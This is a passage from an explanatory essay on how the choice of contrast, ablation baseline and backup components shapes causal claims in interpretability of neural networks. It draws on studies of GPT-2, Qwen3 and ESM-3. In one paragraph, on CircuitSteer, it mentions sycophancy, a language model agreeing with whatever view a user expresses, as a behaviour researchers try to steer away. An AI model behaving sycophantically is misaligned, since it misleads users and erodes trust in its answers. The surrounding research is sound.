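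The frequency of the model's answers makes the gap less surprising. When the words overlap completely, it answers "entailment" 64.4% of the time, "contradiction" 29.2% and "neutral" only 6.3%, so overlap is a strong sign against "neutral" in particular. The figure of 0.006 does not prove that overlap has no effect on the choice between "entailment" and "contradiction", because the method removes only information that a linear classifier can find, and earlier layers may already have used the overlap information.

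Miller distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q did not happen, from "Why P here but Q there?", where both happened in different cases. Activation patching involves both. The logit difference compares "Mary" with an answer the model did not give, and the run on the corrupted sentence is a second case, in which the model did give that answer. Ylikoski treats the second case as a stand-in for a claim about what might have happened in the first. Even so, a researcher can change either the word whose logit is subtracted or the corrupted sentence without changing the other.

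### A feature that seemed to come from nowhere

Researchers can also choose to explain an outcome inside the network. Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) shows how much this can add, using a circuit that Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M, a small language model. When a text contains items numbered 1, 2 and 3, the model predicts "4". The circuit's components are features from sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of patterns, many of which people can describe in words.

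When the target was the logit difference, the circuit contained a fourth-layer attention feature that promotes the next item in a series, but no earlier feature was connected to it. Taken at face value, the circuit did not explain how the model gets from the numbers in the text to the idea of a next number.

Mueller kept the method and changed only the target, from the logit difference to the activation of the succession feature. The new circuit contained features and connections that the old one lacked. Features in the earliest layer detect particular numbers. They feed features that detect runs of numbers in any order, and these feed features that detect increasing runs. A parallel chain leads from features that respond to all commas to features that respond to commas in lists of numbers. Mueller concludes that the succession feature responds mainly to numerical series, a narrower range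 of inputs than its label had suggested.

Mueller calls the case an anecdote. It concerns one feature of one small model, and Mueller interpreted the features by hand. Some of the features found may also reflect the sample of texts more than the behaviour, since several respond to numbers inside citation marks, which happened to be common in those texts. The two circuits also don't show whether the number detectors had no effect on the original logit difference or an effect too small to pass the threshold for inclusion. Either way, the circuits are compatible, because one lists what affects the choice of "4" over another token and the other lists what affects the succession feature.

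### The boulder and the hiker

The number detectors matter to the succession feature, and the succession feature matters to the output, yet the detectors do not show up as mattering to the output. According to Mueller, this can happen because this kind of dependence is not transitive: C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A.

The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker sees it and ducks, and the hiker survives. Let B be 1 if the boulder rolls, D be 1 if the hiker ducks, and S be 1 if the hiker survives:

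D = B
S = 1 − B × (1 − D)

When the boulder is rolling, an intervention that stops the hiker from ducking changes S from 1 to 0, so survival depends on ducking. Ducking depends on the boulder, because without a boulder D is 0. But if an intervention removes the boulder and the hiker responds as usual, S is still 1. The boulder both threatens the hiker and prompts the ducking, and these two effects on survival cancel out.

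The boulder is still a direct cause of S by Woodward's definition, because it affects S when an intervention holds D at 0, but it is not a total cause. An experimenter who admits only components with a total effect on the output applies this stricter test and would leave the boulder out of the explanation of the hiker's survival. The hiker's ducking would then look unprompted, as the succession feature did.

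Mueller borrows two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee transitivity. The first variable must be able to produce every value of the middle variable, and every causal path from the first variable to the last must run through the middle one. The boulder case violates the second condition because the boulder can reach the hiker without any ducking. Both conditions will usually fail in a neural network. Many neurons jointly determine the value of a later one, so a single neuron rarely controls its whole range, and many paths bypass any given component. In a transformer, the residual stream provides such paths by design. The complete stream at the end of a layer does act as a bottleneck, but it is too large a unit to interpret.

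Measuring effects on a continuous scale does not solve the problem. One component may strongly affect a second, which strongly affects the output, yet the first may have little effect on the output because it also triggers something that counteracts the change. Mueller therefore recommends reading each connection in a circuit as a claim only about its two ends. Someone who wants to know whether the number detectors affect the output has to test that directly.

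Researchers who require an effect on the output miss components that explain how the model builds its intermediate concepts, but if they admit everything that affects any component already in the circuit, the circuit soon becomes too large to understand. Mueller suggests keeping at least some local connections when the aim is to predict how a model will generalise, and says that components with a direct effect on the output may be enough for editing or shrinking the model.

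### Parts of a mechanism

Philosophers of biology reached a similar point by asking which parts of an organism belong to the mechanism behind something it does. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study complex AI systems in the same way, by breaking a capacity into sub-functions, assigning these to parts of the network and checking the assignments by experiment.

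The best-known test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism is mutual manipulability, from Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A part's activity is relevant to a phenomenon if experimenters can change the phenomenon by intervening on the part, and can also change the part's activity by intervening on the phenomenon. If neither works, the part is irrelevant. In a language model, an experimenter might ablate a name mover and see whether the model still chooses the right name, then switch the input from other text to indirect-object sentences and see whether the name mover behaves differently. Both halves of the test refer to a particular phenomenon, so a part counts as a component only relative to a phenomenon and can pass for one but fail for another.

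Craver required the changes to be interventions in Woodward's sense, but changes to the whole cannot meet this requirement. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) explains that the behaviour of a whole cannot change without some change in its parts. Anything that changes the whole therefore also changes parts, and on Craver's own assumptions it does so by a path that does not run through the whole. But an intervention on the whole, with respect to a part, must affect the part only through the whole. The half of the test that requires intervening on the phenomenon can therefore never be applied.

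Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 by redescribing the phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output. To intervene on it, experimenters change the input, which is no harder than any other intervention. Their new criterion, matched interlevel experiments, has four conditions, and each has a close counterpart in work on language models:

- Blocking the part's activity while the input is present changes the output, as in noising or ablation.
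- Stimulating the part's activity produces the output, as in denoising.
- When the input leads to the output in the ordinary way, the part is active, as researchers can check by recording a clean run.
- The activity that experimenters block or stimulate matches, in kind and range, the activity they record in the ordinary case.

Baumgartner and Casini think that this reply gives up too much. Craver had wanted a relation between wholes and parts that differs from causation, but on the new account a relevant part is just one that lies causally between the input and the output. Meeting the four conditions is also sufficient to establish relevance but not necessary for it, as Craver and colleagues accept. For example, removing one kidney may not disturb the regulation of the blood, because the other compensates, yet both kidneys are relevant to it. Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own theory,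 No De-Coupling, on which the unbreakable link between a phenomenon and its parts is evidence for a relation other than causation.

Only part of this criticism is a problem for work on networks. Researchers who patch components are looking for causes between an input and an output, so it matters little to them if "being part of the mechanism" means only that. But nearly every component of a transformer lies between the input and the output, so this criterion cannot produce a short list unless researchers also specify which difference in input and which difference in output they mean. A component that fails the four conditions may also still be relevant.

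The test also needs care when a part merely responds to a task. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) points out that a brain region may become active whenever people recall something because it lies downstream of the regions that do the recalling. Removing a region may abolish recall only because the surgery makes neighbouring tissue swell. Overwriting a component of a network has no such side effects on its neighbours, but an attention head can still respond to names without helping to choose one.

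Siegel and Craver use the gas law, pV = nRT, to show why it matters to say what we are explaining. In their example, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The law helps explain why, since it describes how volume and pressure depend on temperature. But it does not explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that regularity in precise terms. To explain the regularity, we have to describe the molecules.

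Kästner and Crook's example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, has the same structure. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. The label explains that one output, but not why labels affect CLIP's classifications. To explain that, researchers had to look inside the model, where they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

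### An unfinished sentence

The claim that a component is relevant is neither true nor false until someone specifies the behaviour it is relevant to. Similarly, "Lyon is north" is incomplete without "of Marseille" or "of Paris", but the completed claim is not a matter of opinion. Woodward's definition has always been relative to an outcome, because X is a cause of some Y. If this relativity made relevance subjective, all causal claims would be subjective.

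The invented heads support this reading. Moving from "are rather than is" to "are rather than were" required no new experiment, because a single run gives the logits of every token. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 1.26 billion pairs. The network determines how each change to each component affects each pair, whichever pair interests the researchers. So two teams that publish different lists, one for "are" and "is" and the other for "are" and "were", are not disagreeing. Ylikoski makes the same point about the social sciences, where many explanations that seem to compete answer different questions.

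An objectivist might try to avoid choosing an outcome by finding one that is determined by the network itself. The complete set of logits is a candidate, but almost every component affects it, so it doesn't narrow down which components are relevant. Another candidate is the training loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to the actual next token relative to all the others. The loss is a good outcome to study, but it is still one contrast among many. A component's average effect on the loss over a large body of text explains little about why the model wrote "are" rather than "is".

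Experimental results can give researchers a reason to redefine the behaviour they set out to explain. Marks and colleagues studied what looked like a single behaviour, continuing a numbered list, and found two mechanisms: one that promotes the next item in a series and another that copies earlier elements of the text. Their question had a true answer, but their description of the behaviour grouped together two things that the network does separately. It would be odd for a finding like this to count as a reason to change the description if the choice were only a matter of taste.

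An objectivist can therefore accept that relevance is always relevance to an outcome. A disagreement would count against objectivism if it persisted after both sides had specified the outcome. The railway switch example shows how such a disagreement could arise. Even if both sides specify the outcome as "the passengers arrived at the station", they can disagree about whether setting the switch to "local" made the difference, because it did compared with "broken" but not compared with "express".

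## What value the component is compared with

The railway switch had only two settings besides "local", so the alternatives were easy to list. A language model component's activation consists of one or more numbers, each of which could have taken almost any value, so an experimenter has to choose a particular replacement. This replacement is the contrast on the side of the cause, the value with which the actual activation is compared. Two teams can therefore agree exactly on the behaviour they are explaining and still rank the components differently because they chose different replacements.

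### Four ways to replace an activation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two were the same. One thing that varied was the value the researchers wrote over a component. Besides zero, an average or a value from another input, some use a value produced by random noise. Each choice measures something different:

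- Zero ablation shows how much the output depends on everything the component contributes, including any part that is the same on every input.
- Mean ablation shows how much depends on the way the component's activation on the present input departs from its average.
- Resampling shows how much depends on the difference between the present input and the one that supplies the new value.
- Noise ablation adds random numbers to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the words of the input, and uses the value the component takes on this scrambled input. The change shows how much depends on whatever the noise destroyed.

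The first three are easiest to compare for a component whose effect on the output is proportional to its activation. Let a be the activation, ā its average, a′ its value on the other input and w the factor of proportionality. The output then falls by

zero ablation: w·a
mean ablation: w·(a − ā)
resampling: w·(a − a′)

The first line equals the second plus w·ā, the component's constant contribution, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps.

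For such a component, resampling from many inputs and averaging the results gives the same answer as mean ablation, but this isn't true in general. Suppose the toy network from earlier, with output m = 3A + 2·max(B, C) + 4K − 5, only receives inputs on which one of B and C is 1 and the other is 0, each equally often. The larger of the two is always 1, so copying both values from another input doesn't change m. Mean ablation replaces both values with their average, 0.5, which lowers the larger value from 1 to 0.5 and m by 1.

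### Potential and actual difference-makers

On the toy network's original clean input, zeroing K lowers m by 4, more than zeroing A does. Replacing K's value with its value from the corrupted input leaves m unchanged, because K is 1 on both inputs.

Biologists explain an organism's traits by its genes and treat the rest of the cell as background, although the traits depend on both. In *Causes that Make a Difference*, the philosopher of biology C. Kenneth Waters (2007) argues that something besides the biologists' interests can justify this. He distinguishes potential from actual difference-makers. A potential difference-maker is any factor that would change the outcome if it changed, so it is a cause by Woodward's test. An actual difference-maker also varies in the population under study, and the outcome varies as a result. In the classic experiments on fruit flies, many factors could have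 altered eye colour, but only one gene differed from fly to fly, and that difference fully explained why their eyes differed. Likewise, of the toy network's two inputs, A is an actual difference-maker and K only a potential one.

One objection is that somebody has to choose the population, so the distinction depends on interests. Waters replied that this "conflates the identification of a cause with the specification of an effect". Our interests determine which effect we study, but not what causes it. Objectivists about neural networks could say the same about the choice of a corrupted input.

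In *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, Northcott (2009) agrees with Waters that once someone has specified a population and a difference within it, the facts alone determine the actual difference-makers. But whoever chooses the population also chooses which values of the possible causes to consider. Suppose that flies without a certain protein would also have eyes of a different colour. Having the protein rather than lacking it is then as much a cause of eye colour as having one version of the gene rather than another. The protein fails to count as an actual difference-maker only because every fly in the experiment had it.

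Northcott's objection also applies to the toy network. Let the outcome be a right answer (m positive) and its contrast a wrong answer (m negative). On the usual corrupted input, A, B and C are 0, K is 1, and m is −1. On a second corrupted input, B, C and K are 0, A is 1, and m is −2. Copying A's clean value into the first run corrects the answer, while copying K's does nothing. In the second run, K's clean value corrects the answer and A's does nothing. The outcome and its contrast are the same in both experiments, so the difference between the results must come from the comparison input.

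Could an objectivist avoid the choice by always comparing with zero, on the grounds that zero is simply the component's absence? Miller and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that the zero point is arbitrary, and a change of notation shows why. Replace K by K′ = K − 1 and write

m = 3A + 2·max(B, C) + 4K′ − 1

The output is the same as before on every input. But K′ is 0 on both the clean and the corrupted input, so zero ablation now has no effect, where previously it had the largest one. Swapping values between inputs gives the same results in both versions. It is still an objective fact that m would be 0 if K were 0, which in the second version means that m would be 0 if K′ were −1. But nothing in the network determines which of these values counts as "absent". Zero is a natural choice for someone who plans to delete an attention head permanently, since the model will then have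 to run without the head's contribution.

### Twelve neurons that hardly vary

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found components much like K in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The outcome was the margin, the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the wrong one. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons from two layers by how much zeroing them lowered this margin. Setting all 12 to zero at the last token of the prompt reduced the margin by 27%.

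This result passed the usual checks. Zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers left the margin almost unchanged. The selected neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive. Across all possible subsets of the 12, those with the largest effects on one wording of a question also had the largest effects on other wordings. The same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two options. On ten questions not used in the selection, zeroing the selected neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

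Yavuz then gave the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions, and the median change in the margin was 1% or less. This held whether or not the other question had the same correct letter, and also when Yavuz used averages over other capital questions.

Zeroing a neuron changed it about twenty times as much as swapping did, which explains the difference in their effects. A neuron's value on one question typically differed from its average on the others by only 0.12, while its typical size was 2.53. If the effect were proportional to the change, swapping would move the margin by only about 1%, which fits what Yavuz found.

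The model does still rely on these neurons. Their nearly constant signal cannot just favour one letter, because it would then help when that letter was right and hurt when it was wrong. It more probably strengthens a preference that other parts of the network have formed, which would make it a background condition for the answer. But the experiment gave no evidence that the neurons carry information about Paris in particular, though a researcher who stopped after the first set of checks could easily have concluded that they were "capital-city neurons".

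Yavuz therefore recommends using both the random-neuron control and a content-matched control, which replaces activations with values from similar inputs. The content-matched control can also confirm that a group is sensitive to content. In Yavuz's second study, on two-step riddles, values from other riddles did disrupt the answers. The capital-city result comes from one small model and twenty questions, all in the same quiz format. If the neurons encode that the answer should be a letter, for instance, their values might be very different on a page from a novel, and swapping in those values might lower the margin after all.

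### One circuit with many scores

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with resampling, and logit differences with probabilities. They found that the conclusions of patching experiments depend on both choices, and they recommended best practices. Miller and colleagues later varied more of the method and concluded that there is often no clearly correct practice for some of the choices.

Their main case was the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had tested it by running the model on ordinary sentences of the task and ablating the heads outside the circuit. They replaced those heads' outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference between the right name and the wrong one.

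Miller and colleagues then changed one choice at a time. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions in the sentence, but they had tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit typically gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Replacement values from single sentences gave lower scores than averages did, although the difference was not statistically significant when they ablated connections. Ablating at every position in the sentence also lowered the scores, and averaging over more sentences raised them.

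The order of the arithmetic also affects the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a much higher figure. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit keeps 89% of the average logit difference. The percentages for the separate sentences are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

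The percentage can become very large when the full model has almost no preference between the names, and some sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these extremes, the scores vary widely, with the middle half covering a range of up to 50 percentage points. The 87% figure means that the circuit reproduces most of the model's behaviour on average, but it fails to do so on many individual sentences.

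Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues say that anyone who describes a circuit as connections at certain positions should ablate connections at those positions, because the score otherwise measures a different circuit. They examined the replacement value in tiny transformers whose mechanism nobody disputes, because researchers compile them directly from a written program instead of training them.

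One such program computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. In the compiled model, an attention head uses a connection from the input only to get each character's position in the sequence. Positions are numbered the same way in every text, so resampling leaves this information intact and makes the connection seem unnecessary. Zeroing the connection destroys the information, and the model fails.

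Conmy and colleagues had used this model to test ACDC and two other search methods. They counted the connection as part of the true circuit, which is correct for zero ablation. But all three methods relied on resampling or an approximation of it, so they scored lower for omitting a connection that resampling cannot detect. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit as the connections that matter under resampling, and adapted the other two methods to score connections instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, both in this model and in a second one that reverses its input.

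The slogan "the ablation determines the task" comes from these results, but Miller and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the ablation "partly determines the task". In their example, the indirect-object circuit, researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. They should use averages if they take that for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name.

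The second piece of advice depends on which inputs go into the average. Every sentence in Wang and colleagues' comparison set calls for a name, so their averages preserve the information that a name is needed. Most ordinary text does not call for a name at any given point, so an average over web pages would remove that information, much as zeroing does. A description of a mean ablation experiment therefore needs to specify which inputs were averaged.

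### When the comparison changes little

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits in the protein model ESM-3 show considerable stability when the comparison changes. This matters because if every change of comparison produced a completely different circuit, it would be hard to believe that circuits describe networks at all. ESM-3 is trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with small differences. When an amino acid is missing from one copy, the model can fill it in from the other.

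To find the components responsible, Pomerants and colleagues damaged the intact copy and used the resulting activations as comparison values. They built circuits using four kinds of damage: replacing every amino acid with the one most similar to it, replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones, shuffling the segment, and masking it completely. As a control, they applied the same damage to a segment equally far away on the other side of the gap. This worsened the model's predictions much less.

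The four kinds of damage led to circuits of different sizes, but the smallest circuits, found with similar amino acids, lay largely inside the others. Each circuit also remained about as faithful when the researchers tested it with a different kind of damage. When they shuffled the segment instead of using similar amino acids, they found 83% of the same neurons again, but only 74% of those that respond to biological properties, such as chemical similarity. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the comparison affects the circuit's size more than its mechanism.

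This is good evidence that the circuits share a core that does not depend on how the repeat is corrupted. It is weaker evidence against question-relativity, because all four corruptions destroy the repeat and leave the rest of the protein unchanged. All four therefore address the same question of why the model fills the gap correctly with a repeat rather than without one. Components that respond in the same way to any protein could still be missing from all four circuits.

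Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *CircuitSteer*. To steer a language model away from a behaviour, they first find features associated with it. They link features in neighbouring layers that are active on the same text and point in similar directions, then keep the links that are more common in examples of the behaviour than in a contrast set. They find these links by observation rather than intervention, but the contrast set serves the same purpose as a comparison input. They then average the directions of the linked features in each layer and steer the model with the resulting vectors.

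One test on Gemma-2-2B kept the toxic prompts fixed and replaced the harmless ones in the contrast set with unrelated web text. The old and new sets of links had an overlap of only 0.07, where 1 means identical. The old and new steering vectors were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, and the new ones still reduced the average toxicity score, by 0.12 instead of 0.17. Changing the contrast set would therefore have overturned a claim about which links belong to the circuit, but not one about which direction reduces toxicity.

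Neither claim held for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever view the user expresses. The examples were multiple-choice questions, and with web text as the contrast set, the method found none of the original links and steering had no effect. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that features specific to sycophancy do not stand out when the contrast set lacks the multiple-choice format. This cannot be the whole explanation, because even a fresh contrast set from the same domain cut the effect of steering from 0.07 to 0.01.

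### Values the network never produces

Woodward's conditions don't require the new value to be one that the component takes in normal use. Zeroing Yavuz's neurons is therefore a legitimate intervention, although it moves them far outside their range on the capital questions. Some researchers worry that a network's behaviour in such a state is weak evidence of how it normally works.

Interventions can produce unnatural states even when every number comes from a real run, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and on real inputs the pair always lies within a circle of radius r around the origin. One input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, at a distance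 of √2·r (about 1.41r) from the origin. Grant and colleagues prove that mixing of this kind eventually leaves the natural region if the region has any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also examined three common intervention methods in real networks, and all three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

Such a divergence is harmless if the direction in which an activation is unusual does not affect the later layers, because the output stays the same. It is dangerous when the unusual value activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the kind in question.

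The worked example has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network answers "A" if the sum of the three outputs is positive and "B" otherwise. The example uses two natural inputs for each answer. The experimenters compute the average difference between the activations for A and those for B, add it to the activations for B, and check whether the answer changes.

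| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched runs give the answer "A", but they use different units. In the first, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. The second uses unit 1, as the network does on one of the natural A inputs. The answer alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so it can't confirm that the experimenters have found how the network recognises A.

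The experiment shows that unit 3 is a cause of the answer by Woodward's test. On the natural inputs, unit 3 is only a potential difference-maker, like K, except that its constant value is zero. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the experiment is used to claim. The first patched run is good evidence that adding this vector makes the network answer "A", which may be all that someone steering the network needs to know, but it is poor evidence about how the network arrives at "A" on its own.

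Other side effects appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example so that the patched network still answers "A" in one context but gives a third answer, "C", in another, where the unpatched network would not give it. Finding every such case would require testing every possible context. They propose a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the divergence without making the interventions less accurate. They add that a smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways.

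### Averages over stated tests

Restricting experiments to natural values still leaves open which natural values to use, and how often. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the usual patching and ablation scores in a common form:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

Here X is an input, I is an intervention, Y is the score of a single test from 0 to 1, and E is the average. D is the population of inputs and Π is the population of interventions, including the replacement values. Changing D or Π changes the quantity researchers measure, even if the network, the component and the formula for Y stay the same.

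In the toy network, the two conflicting results for K are the extreme cases of resampling. Suppose K is 0 on a share q of the inputs that supply its replacement values. Resampling K then lowers m by 4q on average. At q = 0, m doesn't change, as in the swap, and at q = 1 it falls by 4, as in zero ablation. If A is 0 on all of those inputs, resampling K lowers m more on average than resampling A does once q exceeds three quarters.

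Asiaee measured the same sort of dependence when testing how well simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits imitate the original. Each test gives some hidden units, in both the original and the simplified version, the values they had on a second image, then checks whether the two still give matching answers. Each unit's value is replaced with probability p. With p at 0.2 or below, one simplified version scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on three measures of agreement. At p = 0.5, it scored 0.67 on one measure and 0.58 on another.

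The comparison between rival simplifications also changed with p. Asiaee reduced a layer of 512 units to 128, either by merging units or by removing those that vary least. At p = 0.1, merging scored 0.956 and removal 0.917. At p = 0.5, the scores were 0.483 and 0.493, a difference smaller than the margin of error of 0.046. The claim that merging preserves the computation better is therefore incomplete without the value of p.

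Asiaee's main contribution is a set of confidence intervals that remain valid when researchers check their results as they go or deliberately search for failures. These intervals show how precisely a study has measured its chosen average. Asiaee acknowledges that they do not show that the average captures the mechanism, and recommends reporting results for several choices of Π.

Each test at p = 0.5 changes about half of the units at once instead of a tenth, and the effect of changing one unit can depend on what has happened to the others. The lower scores therefore don't necessarily mean that swapping any particular unit does more damage at that setting.

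## Backup components and joint causes

How much one component matters can depend on what the others are doing. The extreme case is overdetermination, in which an outcome has two causes and either would have been enough. Mueller uses an example from Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it breaks. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

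Components B and C of the toy network, whose output is m = 3A + 2·max(B, C) + 4K − 5, are related in the same way, so each scores 0 under noising. Under denoising, each scores 0.4. On the corrupted input, A, B and C are all 0 and m is −1. Restoring either B or C alone raises m to 1, which recovers 2 of the 5 points between the clean and corrupted runs. A scores 0.6 under both noising and denoising.

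### Needed and enough

The difference between the two directions is easiest to see with logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

| First component | Second component | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts in the top row, with both components at their clean values, and changes one of them. This switches off the AND gate but not the OR gate. Denoising starts in the bottom row and restores one component, which switches on the OR gate but not the AND gate. So noising tests whether a component is needed when the rest of the network is clean, and denoising tests whether it is enough when the rest is corrupted. In the corrupted run, restoring B is enough for a right answer (m above 0), but only because K is 1. If K were 0, restoring B would leave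 m at −3.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, whose output is the sum of its inputs. Noising and denoising both find its components. They classed each connection in circuits from GPT-2 small as AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. Then they removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing one connection of an OR gate did little damage, but this partly follows from the sorting, since a connection was classed as OR only if noising had missed it. The functions of the connected heads are more informative. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates typically joined heads with different functions.

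The gap between the two scores has an exact formula. Let x be the clean input, x* the corrupted one and Z the component. Before dividing by the total gap,

noising effect − denoising effect = m(x) − m(x, Z from x*) − m(x*, Z from x) + m(x*)

For B this is 4 − 4 − 1 − 1 = −2. This quantity is called the interaction between the component and the rest of the network. It is negative for an OR gate, positive for an AND gate and zero for a sum.

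In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the noising and denoising effects of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, using corrupted sentences with three unrelated names. One name mover had the largest denoising effect, 2.58 logits, but only the twelfth-largest noising effect, 0.29. An earlier head that helps detect repeated names had the second-largest noising effect but a denoising effect of only 0.02, because its signal is of little use in a sentence where no name is repeated.

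Over all heads, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.51. The correlation rose to 0.92 when the corrupted sentences only swapped the two names, and was as low as 0.10 in a larger model on the task of continuing a range of years. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain why similar inputs help by proving that the interaction is limited by how much the component's value changes between the two inputs, how much the rest of the network changes, and how sharply the later computation curves. The choice of corrupted input therefore affects both the score in each direction and how much the two directions disagree.

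### Whose rock broke the bottle

Theories of actual causation are accounts of which events caused a particular outcome. The best known comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who test whether the outcome depends on a factor while other variables are held at chosen values. If we hold Billy's throw at "no throw", the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so Suzy's throw is a cause. The same reasoning makes Billy's throw a cause too. Halpern and Pearl restrict which values may be chosen, because otherwise far too many things would count as causes.

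In 2015 Halpern proposed a stricter version, which allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. Both children threw, so neither throw passes the test alone. The two throws pass together, because the bottle would have survived if neither child had thrown, and each throw is therefore part of a cause. The two versions define "cause" differently, but they agree on every row of the OR table. If a question specifies whether Billy still throws, both versions give the same answer about whether the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw.

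Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. This is pre-emption, as in the earlier case of the two gunmen. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the equations are

Suzy hits = Suzy throws
Billy hits = Billy throws × (1 − Suzy hits)
bottle breaks = max(Suzy hits, Billy hits)

If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause by the same test, since Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws.

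This verdict does not depend on anyone's interests. A parent who worries only about Billy may have good reason to scold him for throwing, but not for breaking the bottle. People's ratings of joint causes do vary with how normal each cause is, but normality cannot change which rock hit. The verdict does require a model with variables for whether each rock hit, because with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, the case looks exactly like overdetermination. This favours objectivism, since adding the missing variables corrects an omission without changing the question. In a neural network, researchers can record every intermediate value, so they need not leave such variables out.

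Pre-emption is also harder to detect by patching. If both children throw in the clean run and neither throws in the corrupted run, "Billy hits" is 0 in both, so copying its value in either direction changes nothing. Denoising finds B and C in the toy network because both are active in the clean run, but it misses a backup that stays inactive in that run. To find the backup, an experimenter has to remove Suzy's hit and let Billy's rock hit instead.

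In 2024, Mueller classified the known cases of redundancy in language models as pre-emption and noted that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. Causes in a network usually add up, so each makes some measurable difference. Chen and colleagues' OR gates come closer to true overdetermination, but they fall short of it if each input still has a small effect.

### Heads that take over

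Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking their circuit for omissions. They removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once, and the logit difference between the right and the wrong name fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to supply the right name. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the strongest direct influence after the removal and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two favoured the wrong name.

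Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal by setting the name movers to zero. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise sustained the behaviour, they removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their values from the intact run, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This is not a pure case of pre-emption, because the backups already contributed something before the name movers were removed.

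In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported that later layers also compensate for the loss of a whole layer. They called this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then looked for compensation after the loss of single heads, on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the logit of the correct next token without going through later components. They compared this with how much the logit fell when they replaced the head's output. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

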